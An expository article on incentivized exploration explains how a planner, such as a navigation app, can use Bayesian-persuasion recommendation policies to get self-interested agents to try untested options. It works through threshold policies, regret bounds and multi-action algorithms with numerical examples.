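# How a social planner can steer myopic agents through information alone

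## The planner's problem and why full disclosure fails

Incentivized exploration is the study of how a planner can get self-interested people to try uncertain options by choosing what to tell them, without paying or compelling anyone. Economists and computer scientists took up the subject around 2013, and some of them call it Bayesian exploration. The usual example is a navigation app, which can judge a road only from the phones of people who have just driven it. The app needs drivers on every plausible route, including routes that look slow, but each driver only wants to get home quickly. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014), one of the papers that founded the field, reports that the president and cofounder of Waze acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about it. The driver's trip then improves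 the advice for everyone behind. The paper adds that Waze has to limit such trips, or it will put drivers off using the app.

Much the same happens with restaurants, hotels and doctors. Whoever tries an unfamiliar one risks a bad experience, while most of the benefit goes to people who read about it later. One that looks second best on little evidence can therefore stay untried indefinitely.

### The model, one round at a time

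The basic model, as Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, sets it out, has T agents who arrive one after another and face the same two actions. Each action has a mean reward between 0 and 1, written μ₁ and μ₂. These means never change, and nobody knows them. What everybody shares is a prior, a probability distribution over the two means that they hold before anyone has tried anything. Write m₁ and m₂ for the expected rewards under the prior, and number the actions so that m₁ is at least m₂. Action 1 is then the default action, the one an agent would choose if told nothing. Each round runs as follows:

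1. The planner sends a message to the next agent.
2. The agent reads it and chooses an action.
3. The agent collects a reward, which may vary randomly around that action's mean.
4. The planner records the action and the reward. No other agent sees them.

The record never contains the reward the other action would have given. Somebody therefore has to explore, meaning try an action to learn its reward, when exploitation (choosing whatever looks best on present knowledge) would mean choosing a different one.

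Each agent is myopic. It acts once and picks the action with the highest expected reward for itself, given the prior, the planner's message, its place in line and its knowledge of how the planner composes messages. The planner wants to maximize social welfare, the expected sum of all the agents' rewards, but it cannot pay agents or overrule them. Its one advantage is information asymmetry, because it knows how earlier agents fared and the current agent does not.

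*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) assigns payoffs to the roads in the example. Drivers choose between a parkway, whose payoff on a given day is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and an interstate, whose payoff is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. One trip reveals a road's payoff for the whole day. The parkway averages 2 and the interstate 0, so the first driver takes the parkway regardless of the app's message.

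If the app then stays silent, every driver reasons as the first one did, and the average payoff is 2. Under full disclosure, the app instead shows every driver all the earlier trips. The second driver then tries the interstate only if the parkway paid less than 0, which happens one day in six. On the other five days, everybody stays on the parkway all day, even though the interstate is the better road on a quarter of those days. Drivers late in the line average about 2.25, compared with 2.6 if they always knew the better road. Full disclosure therefore beats silence but achieves less than half of the possible gain over silence.

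### Why recommending an action is enough

In principle the planner could send anything: statistics, selected reviews, a vague hint. The theory usually works with something plainer, a recommendation policy. This is a rule, fixed and announced in advance, that turns the history of outcomes into the action recommended to the next agent. The recommendation to agent t is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if an agent who knows the prior, the policy and its place in line does best to follow it. Formally, for each action a that the planner might recommend, and with b as the other action,

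E[ μₐ − μ_b | the planner recommends a to agent t, and all earlier agents followed ] ≥ 0.

The condition on earlier agents is there because the meaning of a recommendation depends on the planner's data, which depends on what earlier agents did. Some treatments require a strict inequality when a is action 2, on the assumption that an indifferent agent takes the default.

We only need to check that agents will follow a recommendation of action 2. The prior implies that action 2 is no better than the default when averaged over everything the planner might say. So if action 2 looks better when the planner recommends it, it must look no better when the planner recommends the default, and an agent told to take the default will be willing to do so.

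The planner can limit itself to recommending actions without reducing social welfare. Economists call the argument for this the revelation principle, after work by Roger Myerson. Under any messaging policy, each message leads the agent to choose some action, and the planner can replace the message with the name of that action. An agent who hears "action 2" then knows only that the original message was one of those that would have led it to choose action 2. Action 2 had the higher expected reward under each of those messages, so it also has the higher expected reward on average across them. The agent therefore follows the recommendation, and because every agent chooses the same action as before, social welfare is unchanged.

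The argument relies on some strong assumptions. The agent must have no information beyond the prior and the message, and it must be a consistent Bayesian. Slivkins points out that real people may dislike being singled out as test subjects, or may resist advice that comes without supporting evidence. The argument also assumes commitment, meaning that the planner keeps to the policy it announced and agents know this. Without commitment, agents could not tell what to infer from a recommendation.

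### The benchmark: a planner who gives orders

If agents always obey, what remains is a pure learning problem that computer scientists call the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing several slot machines. An algorithm picks an action each round, sees the reward and tries to do well overall. A BIC recommendation policy is therefore a bandit algorithm that has to satisfy one extra constraint, and the standard yardstick for such algorithms carries over. Regret is the total reward lost compared with choosing the best action every time:

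Regret(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[ sum of the T rewards ].

Averaging regret over the prior gives Bayesian regret. The minimum standard for a bandit algorithm is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of agents, so the average regret per agent goes to zero.

A planner who could command agents would have regret of about √T. One simple method is to choose between the two actions at random until the data separate them with high confidence, then always choose the one that looks better. After n trials of an action, its average reward is within about 1/√n of the true mean. If the two means differ by Δ, it takes about 1/Δ² trials to detect the difference. Each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ, which is at most √T when Δ is at least 1/√T. If Δ is smaller, the planner may never detect the difference, but even T wrong choices lose at most √T. Both bounds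 hold up to constants and a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because some pairs of problems are too similar to tell apart in the time available. With a million agents, √T is a thousand, so the regret is about a thousandth of a unit of reward per agent.

The planner's method has to adapt to the data as they come in. With T agents, a planner who fixes the number of trials in advance can only guarantee regret of about T^(2/3). For a million agents, that is ten times the regret of about √T that an adaptive method can guarantee.

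### Full disclosure and the action nobody tries

Under full disclosure, each agent sees the whole history and takes whichever action looks better. Together, the agents run an algorithm that always exploits and never explores on purpose. It was folklore for decades that this goes wrong. Slivkins credits Mark Sellke with the recent general result that, with probability at least m₁ − m₂, no agent ever tries action 2.

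The proof tracks the posterior gap G, which is the expected reward of action 2 minus that of the default, given the data so far. G starts at m₂ − m₁, which is negative when the default looks strictly better. Agents try action 2 only when G is at least zero.

Like any properly updated estimate, G is also a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its current value. Suppose we stop when an agent first tries action 2, or after the last agent if none does. By the optional stopping theorem, the expected value of G at that point is still m₂ − m₁.

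Now split the two cases. If the clock stopped because an agent tried action 2, G was at least 0. If nobody ever tried it, G was at least −1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

m₂ − m₁ ≥ 0 · Pr(action 2 tried) − 1 · Pr(action 2 never tried),

and rearranging gives Pr(action 2 never tried) ≥ m₁ − m₂.

This result holds whatever the shape of the prior and however noisy the rewards, but that generality makes the bound loose. When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two roads' prior means are 0.2 apart, so the theorem guarantees that drivers ignore the interstate at least 20 per cent of the time, whereas the true figure is five days in six.

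Never trying an action causes regret only if that action is the better one. Linear regret therefore requires the neglected action to be better with some fixed positive probability, which follows almost at once when the two means are independent under the prior. Whether anyone tries action 2 depends only on the rewards of the default action, so the event that it is never tried is independent of μ₂, and action 2 keeps its prior chance of being excellent. Whenever it is excellent but never tried, every agent loses by not taking it, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of agents.

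Slivkins makes this explicit for independent priors, with a lower bound on regret of T · (α/2) · (m₁ − m₂) · Pr(μ₂ > 1 − α), where α > 0 is small enough that the default's mean exceeds 1 − 2α with probability at most half the prior difference. The bound shows that regret is linear but is a poor estimate of its size. On the two roads, in the original units, it is roughly 0.0009 per driver, while the actual long-run loss is about 0.35.

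Agents who are less consistent than these perfect Bayesians can also fail to find the better action, as Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) show in *Bandit Social Learning*. Their agents start with some number of samples of each action and see everything that happens afterwards. Each agent scores an action by any number within a confidence interval around its average reward, of half-width √(η/n) after n trials, so η sets how far agents may stray from the average. This covers optimists, pessimists, people who favour recent reviews, and people who choose partly at random. For any such population, the chance that no agent ever picks the better action is at least of order e^(−cη), where c is a constant, so regret is linear as long as η does not grow with T. When agents simply follow the averages and the two actions are of similar quality, the chance of failure shrinks only as one over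 the square root of the number of initial samples.

Optimism is the only bias that helps. When all agents are optimists, the linear part of regret falls exponentially in η, and a small fraction of optimists among ordinary agents is enough for much of this benefit. Removing the linear part entirely requires η to grow like log T, a level of optimism more typical of a well-known bandit algorithm than of real customers. The paper also extends Sellke's theorem to any number of actions, and it proves linear regret for many priors under which one action's rewards are informative about another's, whereas the bound above requires them to be independent. Full disclosure can work well when agents' circumstances differ enough that their ordinary choices spread across the actions, though the known results need strong assumptions about how rewards depend on those circumstances.

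People who use a service several times also have a selfish reason to experiment, and many small experiments might add up. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies agents who each get k consecutive tries, with k at least 2. One example is a person who tries several prompts on an AI system and keeps the best result. An agent's payoff can be any symmetric increasing function of its rewards, such as their sum, maximum or minimum, minus a small cost per try. Agents may also skip a try.

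These agents do explore. One may rationally start with the action that looks worse, because an early success would make it the better bet for the remaining tries. But this only makes sense if k − 1 straight successes could raise that action's estimate above the default's. If action 2 fails enough times at first, even k − 1 straight successes would leave its estimate below the default's, and no later agent tries it. For example, with three tries per agent and a uniform prior on an action 2 that looks worse than the default, there is a positive probability that action 2 is better by a clear margin but is tried at most three times. Regret is again linear for every Beta prior, a standard choice for success rates, provided the cost per try is small enough.

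One exception is when rewards are fixed and only the better of two tries counts. The first agent then tries both actions, which solves the problem. Another is when tries are free, skipping is impossible and only the best result counts. An agent who has already succeeded then has nothing left at stake, and choosing at random among ties keeps exploration going. The model includes a small cost per try to rule out this kind of exploration. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in k, but nobody knows whether the true probability shrinks that fast.

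### Persuading one agent

Full disclosure and silence both leave the second action untried too often. The effect of partial information is easiest to see with only one agent to persuade. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave this problem its modern form, using the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. The judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She never convicts without evidence, and she convicts 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation is perfectly revealing. The investigation that produces the most convictions returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. When the judge hears "guilty", she considers guilt and innocence equally likely and convicts, so 60 per cent of defendants are convicted. She knows exactly how the investigation works, and her decision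 is rational given its result.

Suppose the default action pays a fixed but initially unknown amount, which is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The other action has an expected reward of 0.5, independent of the default's reward. The first agent takes the default, and the planner sees what it paid. Under full disclosure, the second agent switches only if the default paid 0, which has probability 0.4.

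Suppose instead the planner recommends the alternative whenever the default paid 0, and also two thirds of the time when it paid 1. The planner then recommends the alternative with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. The two cases are equally likely given the recommendation, so an agent who hears it expects 0.5 from the default, no more than from the alternative, and is willing to switch. This doubles the chance that the alternative is tried, from 0.4 to 0.8.

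The planner cannot get the agent to switch with probability above 0.8. Whatever the planner says, the agent's estimates of the default must average 0.6, a requirement economists call Bayes plausibility. The estimate is at most 0.5 when the agent switches and at most 1 when it stays. If p is the probability of switching, then 0.5p + (1 − p) must be at least 0.6, so p is at most 0.8. If indifferent agents take the default, the planner has to recommend the other action slightly less often when the default paid 1, so the probability of switching can approach 0.8 but not reach it.

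The extra trials lower the second agent's average payoff from 0.8 under full disclosure to 0.6 under the policy that maximizes exploration. The agent would also average 0.6 with no message at all, so it gains nothing from the planner's information. Whether the extra trials are worth this loss depends on what they might find. If no action can ever yield more than 1, trials made when the default already yields 1 are wasted, and a planner who cares about social welfare would leave them out.

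It also shows why commitment matters. When the default has paid 1, the policy requires the planner to recommend it a third of the time. A planner that only wanted the trial would be tempted to break the rule and recommend the other action every time. An agent who expected this would learn nothing from the recommendation, so they would still value the default at 0.6 and take it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that the grounds for assuming commitment vary a good deal by application. For example, American prosecutors must legally hand over evidence that favours the accused, and a school's grading policy is public and applies to many students at once. For an app, the closest justification is probably reputation, since a long-lived sender who faces a stream of short-lived receivers can, in some circumstances, earn the credibility that the model assumes.

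In the two-road example, the app can tell the second driver only whether the parkway's reward was above or below 1. If it was below 1, its average is 0, the same as the interstate's, so the driver is willing to try the interstate. This raises the chance of a trial from one in six to one in three. Cut-offs of this kind are the best policy when rewards are fixed.

Under some priors, no message from the planner can change what agents do. If the parkway's reward is always between 1 and 3, and the interstate's still averages 0, then the parkway looks better even after the worst possible news about it. The second driver takes it whatever the app says. So does the third, who knows that the second had no reason to do anything else. Kremer and colleagues state the condition for two actions with fixed, independent rewards as a requirement that the default's reward have some chance of being lower than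 the other action's average. Without that chance, the planner cannot get any agent to try the other action, however many agents are in line.

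## Two actions with fixed rewards

Kremer and colleagues solve the planner's problem exactly in its simplest form. There are two actions, and each gives the same reward every time anyone takes it, so one trial of an action reveals its reward. Nobody knows either reward at the start, and the two are independent under the prior. The default's reward is R₁ and action 2's is R₂, with prior means m₁ and m₂ as before.

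Because rewards are fixed, the planner learns an action's reward the first time someone takes it. Agent 1 has only the prior to go on and takes the default, which reveals R₁. Once somebody tries action 2, the planner knows both rewards and can recommend the better action to everyone who follows. The planner therefore only has to decide which agent, if any, should try action 2 first. That choice can depend on R₁, which the planner knows and later agents do not. A policy assigns each possible value of R₁ to the agent, if any, who will try action 2 first when R₁ has that value.

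Kremer and colleagues prove that in the best policy these shares are consecutive intervals, and the earliest agents get the lowest values. Agent 2 makes the trial if R₁ is at most a threshold c₂, agent 3 makes it if R₁ lies between c₂ and a higher threshold c₃, and so on. They call this a threshold policy.

### What fixes each threshold

Agent t may hear "action 2" because the planner already knows both rewards and action 2 turned out better. Or nobody has tried action 2 yet, and R₁ lies in agent t's own interval. In that case the agent gives up R₁ for a gamble worth m₂ on average. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in, so it weighs what it stands to gain in one against what it stands to lose in the other:

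Gain = E[ R₂ − R₁, counted only when R₁ ≤ cₜ₋₁ and R₂ > R₁ ]

Loss = E[ R₁ − m₂, counted only when cₜ₋₁ < R₁ ≤ cₜ ]

All other cases enter the averages as zero. The agent follows the recommendation if the gain is at least as large as the loss.

The gain depends only on earlier thresholds, so the planner can take the agents in order, raising each one's threshold until the loss equals the gain or the interval reaches the top of the range. Leaving slack never helps, because if agent t had some gain to spare, the planner could assign it a few of agent t + 1's cases. In those cases agent t + 1 would get the better of two known actions instead of trying an untested one, and no other agent would be affected.

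Agent 2's gain is zero because no earlier agent can have tried action 2. Its threshold c₂ is set so that the default's average reward, given that the reward is at most c₂, equals m₂. The planner pools bad news about the default with moderately good news, as in single-agent persuasion. From agent 3 onward, the gain can be positive because an earlier agent may already have found that action 2 is better.

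An agent whose gain equals its loss earns m₁ on average, the same as it would have earned with no message. The planner uses the whole value of its information to bring about further trials.

### An example that ends with agent 3

Suppose the default's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and action 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.4. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate the policy before turning to the harder case in which some agents privately know the history.

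Under full disclosure, agent 2 tries action 2 only if the default paid less than 0.4. The other 60 per cent of the time, nobody ever tries it, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that it would have paid 1.

The planner does better by recommending action 2 to agent 2 whenever the default's reward was at most 0.8. When agent 2 gets this recommendation, the default's average reward is 0.4, the same as action 2's, so the agent is willing to follow the recommendation. Chakarov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.799, which makes the agent slightly prefer action 2, so the outcome doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

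Agent 3 can do all the remaining exploration. The planner recommends action 2 to agent 3 if agent 2 found that it paid 1, or if the default paid more than 0.8 and nobody has tried action 2 yet. The expected gain from following is 0.4 × (1 − R₁) integrated over R₁ from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.192. The expected loss is R₁ − 0.4 integrated from 0.8 to 1, which is 0.100. Because the gain exceeds the loss, agent 3 follows the recommendation, and everyone from agent 4 on gets the better action.

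The agents' average payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Full disclosure | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Threshold policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Compared with full disclosure, agents 2 and 3 lose 0.116 between them. Every later agent gains 0.072, so two later agents are enough to make up the difference. The policy withholds information that would have helped agents 2 and 3, but it never leaves them expecting less than the default, which they could have had by ignoring the planner.

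### Why the lowest rewards come first

Instead of using a threshold policy, the planner could mix trials with good advice by recommending action 2 at random, with a small probability, whenever the default looks better. Lowering action 2's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1 shows how much worse this is than a threshold policy.

Agent 2 would now choose action 2 willingly only if the default's reward was below 0.1. This happens with probability 0.1, and action 2 is then better by 0.05 on average, for an expected gain of 0.005. Suppose the planner also recommends action 2 with probability p whenever the default's reward was above 0.1. This happens with probability 0.9, and the default is then better by 0.45 on average, so the expected loss is 0.405p. The agent follows the recommendation only if p is at most 0.005/0.405, or 1/81. With p at 1/81, it tries action 2 about 11 per cent of the time.

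A threshold of 0.2 satisfies the same agent, since the default's average reward below 0.2 is 0.1. Agent 2 then tries action 2 in 20 per cent of cases, nearly twice as many as with random recommendations, which use up some of the agent's limited tolerance on cases where the expected loss is large. Trying action 2 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.8 when the default's reward was 0.9, but by only 0.1 when it was 0.2, so eight trials of the second kind use up as much tolerance as one of the first.

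This smaller loss is one of two reasons for starting with low rewards. The other is that knowing R₂ helps later agents more when R₁ is low, because action 2 is then more likely to be an improvement, and a larger one. Kremer and colleagues use both points in an exchange argument. They consider any policy in which an early agent tries action 2 in some high-reward cases while a later agent tries it in some lower-reward cases. They then swap the two sets of cases, choosing their sizes so that both carry the same total loss. Each low-reward case involves a smaller loss, so the low-reward set must be more probable.

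The early agent is as willing to follow as before. Agents between the two do better, because the planner has now learned R₂ in cases that are more common and where knowing it is worth more. The later agent also does better, since it takes on the same total loss and benefits from the planner's knowledge in the more valuable cases. Agents after that are unaffected. Any policy that is not a threshold policy can therefore be improved, so the best policy is a threshold policy.

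With a success chance of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.2 for agent 2 and about 0.31 for agent 3, 0.41 for agent 4 and 0.51 for agent 5. The steps between thresholds then shrink gradually from about 0.08 to about 0.06, until agent 12 reaches 0.995 and agent 13 takes whatever remains. Agents 2 through 12 each have an expected payoff of exactly 0.5.

In the two-road example, the threshold for driver 2 was 1. The same recursion gives thresholds of about 2.46, 3.57 and 4.45 for drivers 3, 4 and 5, and driver 6 explores in the remaining cases. Kremer and colleagues give 3.23 for driver 3 and have exploration end with driver 4, but they overstate driver 3's gain. They weight it by the probability that the parkway's reward was below 1, when they should use the smaller probability that this happened and the interstate also proved better.

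### How long exploration lasts

The main guarantee is that the number of agents who may receive the worse action is bounded, however long the line is. The difference R₁ − m₂ averages m₁ − m₂ over all values of R₁. Values of R₁ up to c₂ contribute zero to this average, by the choice of c₂, so the agents after agent 2 have a total loss of m₁ − m₂ to absorb. Each can absorb a loss equal to its gain, and gains only grow along the line because the planner knows R₂ in more and more cases. If α is agent 3's gain, at most (m₁ − m₂)/α agents, rounded up, are therefore needed after agent 2.

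When action 2 succeeds with probability 0.4, the bound is 0.1/0.192, which rounds up to the true number, one agent. When it succeeds with probability 0.1, the bound is 0.4/0.018, which rounds up to 23 agents, but the true number is 11.

Only a fixed number of agents can lose anything, so total regret stays bounded and the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the 0.4 example, the policy's total regret is about 0.51 in a line of any length, while under full disclosure every agent from the third on loses 0.072. In the 0.1 example, the policy's total regret is about 0.61. Full disclosure loses about 0.04 per agent, so its total regret is higher from the fifteenth agent onward.

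All this still requires some chance that the default's reward is below m₂. Any positive chance is enough, but a small one makes exploration slow. If action 2's chance of success falls to 0.01, the default's reward is below m₂ only one time in a hundred, and the planner needs about 135 agents to cover every case. The delay adds little regret because action 2 rarely succeeds. Each of those agents loses only 0.005 on average compared with always having the better action, so total regret is still below 0.7.

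In a line of finite length the planner should sometimes stop early. If the default paid 0.99, a trial of action 2 could improve later agents' payoffs by at most 0.01 each, which may not repay the agent who makes it. For agent t, the highest reward at which a trial is still worthwhile is the value θₜ that solves

(T − t) · E[ max(R₂ − θₜ, 0) ] = θₜ − m₂.

The left side is the expected benefit to later agents, and the right side is the expected loss to agent t. The cap falls as fewer agents remain. The optimal policy follows the thresholds already described until one of them would exceed that agent's cap. It then sets that agent's threshold at the cap and ends exploration with that agent. With 100 agents and a success chance of 0.1, this happens at agent 11, whose cap is about 0.91. If the default's reward is higher than that, nobody tries action 2, which is better for the group on average.

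These results cover only two actions. With a third, an agent told to try it has to consider what the planner may know about both of the others. For more than two actions, *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2018) gives the best policy only for priors of a restricted form.

### Agents who know only roughly when they arrived

So far every agent has known its exact place in line, which is the hardest case for the planner. Agent 2 knows that nobody could have tried action 2 before it, so it needs the most reassurance. A driver is more likely to know only whether the trip comes before, during or after the rush hour.

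Kremer and colleagues model this by dividing the line of agents into blocks. Each agent knows its block and considers every position within the block equally likely. For simplicity, agent 1 forms its own block and takes the default. The best policy again uses thresholds, but only the first agent in each block ever makes a blind trial, because an early trial benefits the rest of the block and makes the recommendation more attractive to every agent in it. The incentive constraint now compares the first agent's loss with the whole block's gains.

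The effect is large in the two worked examples. When action 2 succeeds with probability 0.4, agent 2 can try it whatever reward the default gave, as long as agents 2 and 3 cannot tell which of them comes first. This blind trial lowers agent 2's expected reward by 0.1, and the informed recommendation that follows raises agent 3's by 0.2. When action 2 succeeds with probability 0.1, a blind trial lowers expected reward by 0.4, and each informed agent gains 0.05. A block of nine agents is then large enough, because the eight informed agents together gain 0.4, which offsets the loss from the trial. Exploration ends with agent 2 instead of agent 13.

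Merging neighbouring blocks always brings the planner closer to what it could achieve by giving orders. If no agent, including agent 1, knows anything about their place in line, the planner achieves exactly that. To see why, suppose that under the best policy the planner could impose by force, agents told to take action 2 would do better on average by taking the default. Then sending everyone to the default would yield more in total, so the imposed policy would not be the best. The same reasoning applies to agents told to take the default.

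Agents may not stay ignorant of their position, because an agent who learns that it is first in its block would refuse the trial. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a planner who worries about agents wasting effort to find out can use the policy for known positions, under which agents gain nothing from learning their position. How much this concern matters depends on the setting. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, regard some uncertainty about position as a mild assumption, since a customer of a large platform may know the time of day without knowing how many people the platform has already served. This assumption lets them drop the requirement that the planner know what agents believe.

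### Where to spend money

If the planner also has a budget, the best use of it is to pay only agent 2. The published version of *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* mentions this in its closing remarks, and an earlier draft (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2012) gives the argument. An agent who is paid for taking action 2 will accept a larger expected loss. With an expected payout of X, the planner can raise agent 2's threshold until the agent's expected loss equals X rather than zero. An expected payout of m₁ − m₂ is enough to get agent 2 to try action 2 whatever the reward of action 1.

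Suppose a plan pays an agent who comes after agent 2. The planner could move that payment, and the corresponding trials, to the previous agent. Both agents would still be willing to follow the plan, and the planner would learn R₂ sooner. Repeating this step moves all the money to agent 2.

In the 0.1 example, an expected payout of 0.1 to agent 2, or about 0.18 each time the agent makes the trial, raises that agent's threshold from 0.2 to about 0.56. Agent 3's threshold also rises, to 0.64, because the planner is now more likely to have good news for it. If the same money went to agent 3 instead, agent 2's threshold would stay at 0.2 and agent 3's would reach only 0.60.

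Paying agents to try the other action removes the need for secrecy only if the money costs nothing to raise. If the planner has to tax people and each unit of tax wastes even a small amount, it will not pay for every trial. When the default's reward is already close to the maximum, a trial can gain almost nothing, so the planner does not pay for one and still conceals some of what it knows about the default.

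## Many actions with fixed rewards

With three or more actions, the planner has to choose which action to explore first as well as who should explore it. Cohen and Mansour solved this for any number of actions when the default's reward is −1, 0 or +1 and every other action's reward is −1 or +1. The rest of the model is unchanged.

We number the actions in order of prior mean, with the default first. Action j pays +1 with probability pⱼ, so each action after the default has prior mean mⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1.

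### The one case where interests conflict

If the default could yield only −1 or +1, the planner could show everyone the whole history. Agents would stay with the first action that yielded +1, since no action yields more. Until they found one, every action tried so far would have yielded −1, and any untried action would look better, so agents would explore out of self-interest.

This can fail when there is a default with reward 0, but only if some alternatives have negative prior means. The next agent will still choose an action with a positive prior mean, even knowing that the default's reward is 0, so the planner can let agents try all such actions openly. If their rewards are all −1, only the default and the actions with negative prior means remain. The planner's and agents' interests then conflict, because an agent who knew the history would choose the default.

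Cohen and Mansour therefore focus on the case where every alternative has a negative prior mean. Suppose the default pays −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Action 2 pays +1 with probability 0.25, action 3 pays +1 with probability 0.2, and both pay −1 otherwise. The prior means are 0.2, −0.5 and −0.6. Under full disclosure, nobody ever tries another action if the default pays 0, which happens 60 per cent of the time. In those cases, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the other two actions would have paid +1.

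### What the planner knows and what it recommends

The planner's knowledge at any moment is a list of the rewards it has seen, which Cohen and Mansour call an information state. In the state (0, −1, ?), for example, the default paid 0, action 2 paid −1, and nobody has tried action 3. The policy assigns a recommendation to each state:

| Default | Action 2 | Action 3 | Recommendation to the next agent |
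|---|---|---|---|
| ? | ? | ? | Default |
| +1 | ? | ? | Default, from now on |
| −1 | ? | ? | Action 2 |
| −1 | +1 | ? | Action 2, from now on |
| −1 | −1 | ? | Action 3 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Action 3, from now on |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Default, from now on |
| 0 | ? | ? | Action 2 if this agent is its chosen explorer, otherwise the default |
| 0 | +1 | ? | Action 2, from now on |
| 0 | −1 | ? | Action 3 if this agent is its chosen explorer, otherwise the default |
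| 0 | −1 | +1 | Action 3, from now on |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Default, from now on |

In all but two of these states, the planner recommends the action the agent would choose if it knew everything the planner knows. In the other two, (0, ?, ?) and (0, −1, ?), the planner may recommend a blind trial, in which the agent gives up a certain reward of 0 to take an untested action with a negative mean reward.

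As with two actions, agents cannot tell which state the planner is in. If an agent is told to take action 2, the recommendation may be good news, either because action 2 has already paid +1 or because the default paid −1. The default may also have paid 0, in which case the agent is the explorer.

### How much exploration an agent will accept

The planner now has to work out how often it can ask for a blind trial. Let q be the probability, judged before anything happens, that agent t makes a blind trial of action j. The agent loses 1 − 2pⱼ on average in each such trial, because it gives up a reward of 0 for an action with mean reward 2pⱼ − 1, so the expected loss is q(1 − 2pⱼ).

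The expected gain comes from two sources. Let Fⱼ be the probability that the default and all the actions between it and j pay −1. In that event agent j tries action j willingly and expects to do better than −1 by 2pⱼ. For agents after j, somebody has already made that trial. With probability pⱼ it paid +1, which beats the default by 2. Both work out to 2pⱼFⱼ. The other source is earlier blind trials. If S is the total probability that agents before t have made a blind trial of action j, then with probability pⱼS one of them found +1, and agent t gains 1 compared with the default. The agent follows the recommendation as long as

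q(1 − 2pⱼ) ≤ 2pⱼFⱼ + pⱼS.

The planner sets q as high as this allows, or to the remaining probability if that is smaller. For action 2, the remaining probability is the probability that the default pays 0, minus S. For a later action j, it is the probability that the default pays 0 and that earlier agents' blind trials have shown that actions 2 through j − 1 all pay −1, again minus S.

The agent also has to prefer action j to the other alternatives, and the order in which the policy tries actions ensures this. The planner recommends action j only after seeing actions 2 to j − 1 yield −1. The later actions are untested and have lower prior means, so only the comparison with the default can bind.

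In the example, the largest probabilities and the resulting average payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Agent 7 | Agent 8 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trial of action 2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind trial of action 3 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.119 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Average payoff | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.520 |

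For agent 3 and action 2, with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 the default gave a reward of −1 and action 2 gave +1, a gain of 2. With probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 agent 2 made a blind trial that gave +1, a gain of 1. The expected gain is 0.025 × 2 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.075, which equals the expected loss of 0.15 × 0.5.

For agent 4 and action 3, the probability that the default and action 2 both gave −1 and action 3 gave +1 is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.015, which adds 0.03 to the gain. Agent 3's blind trial found +1 with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which adds another 0.01. The loss is 0.0667 × 0.6 = 0.04, so this constraint is also tight.

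The probabilities of a blind trial of action 2 add up to 0.6, the probability that the default's reward is 0. For action 3, they add up to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, because action 3 needs a blind trial only if action 2 also fails, which has probability 0.75.

Until exploration of action j is complete, the planner can raise the probability of a blind trial by a factor of (1 − pⱼ)/(1 − 2pⱼ) from each agent to the next. This factor is 1.5 for action 2 and 4/3 for action 3, so exploration speeds up quickly even from a very small start. If the default paid −1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, and still paid 0 with probability 0.6, agent 2 could make a blind trial with probability only 0.001. The planner would then need 15 agents instead of four to finish exploring action 2.

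Agents 2, 3 and 4 expect a reward of exactly 0.2, the same as with no message. Under full disclosure, agent 2 would average 0.25 and everyone after it 0.28. The planner's policy is worse for the first few agents, but its total reward is higher by agent 7, and from agent 8 on everyone gets the best available action. Its total regret is about 1.7 for any line longer than seven agents, while regret under full disclosure grows by 0.24 per agent indefinitely.

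### One random number picks all the explorers

These probabilities specify how often each agent should explore each action, but the planner still has to turn them into recommendations. Drawing an explorer for each action separately can fail in two ways. The same agent may be drawn for both action 2 and action 3, though it can try only one. Or the explorer of action 3 may come before the explorer of action 2, so the planner would recommend the less promising action while the better one is still untested. In the example, one of these problems would occur about 22 per cent of the time.

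Cohen and Mansour avoid both with a single random number y, which the planner draws uniformly between 0 and 1 before the first agent arrives. For each action, the planner lays the agents' blind-trial probabilities end to end as segments and rescales their total length to 1. The agent whose segment contains y is that action's explorer.

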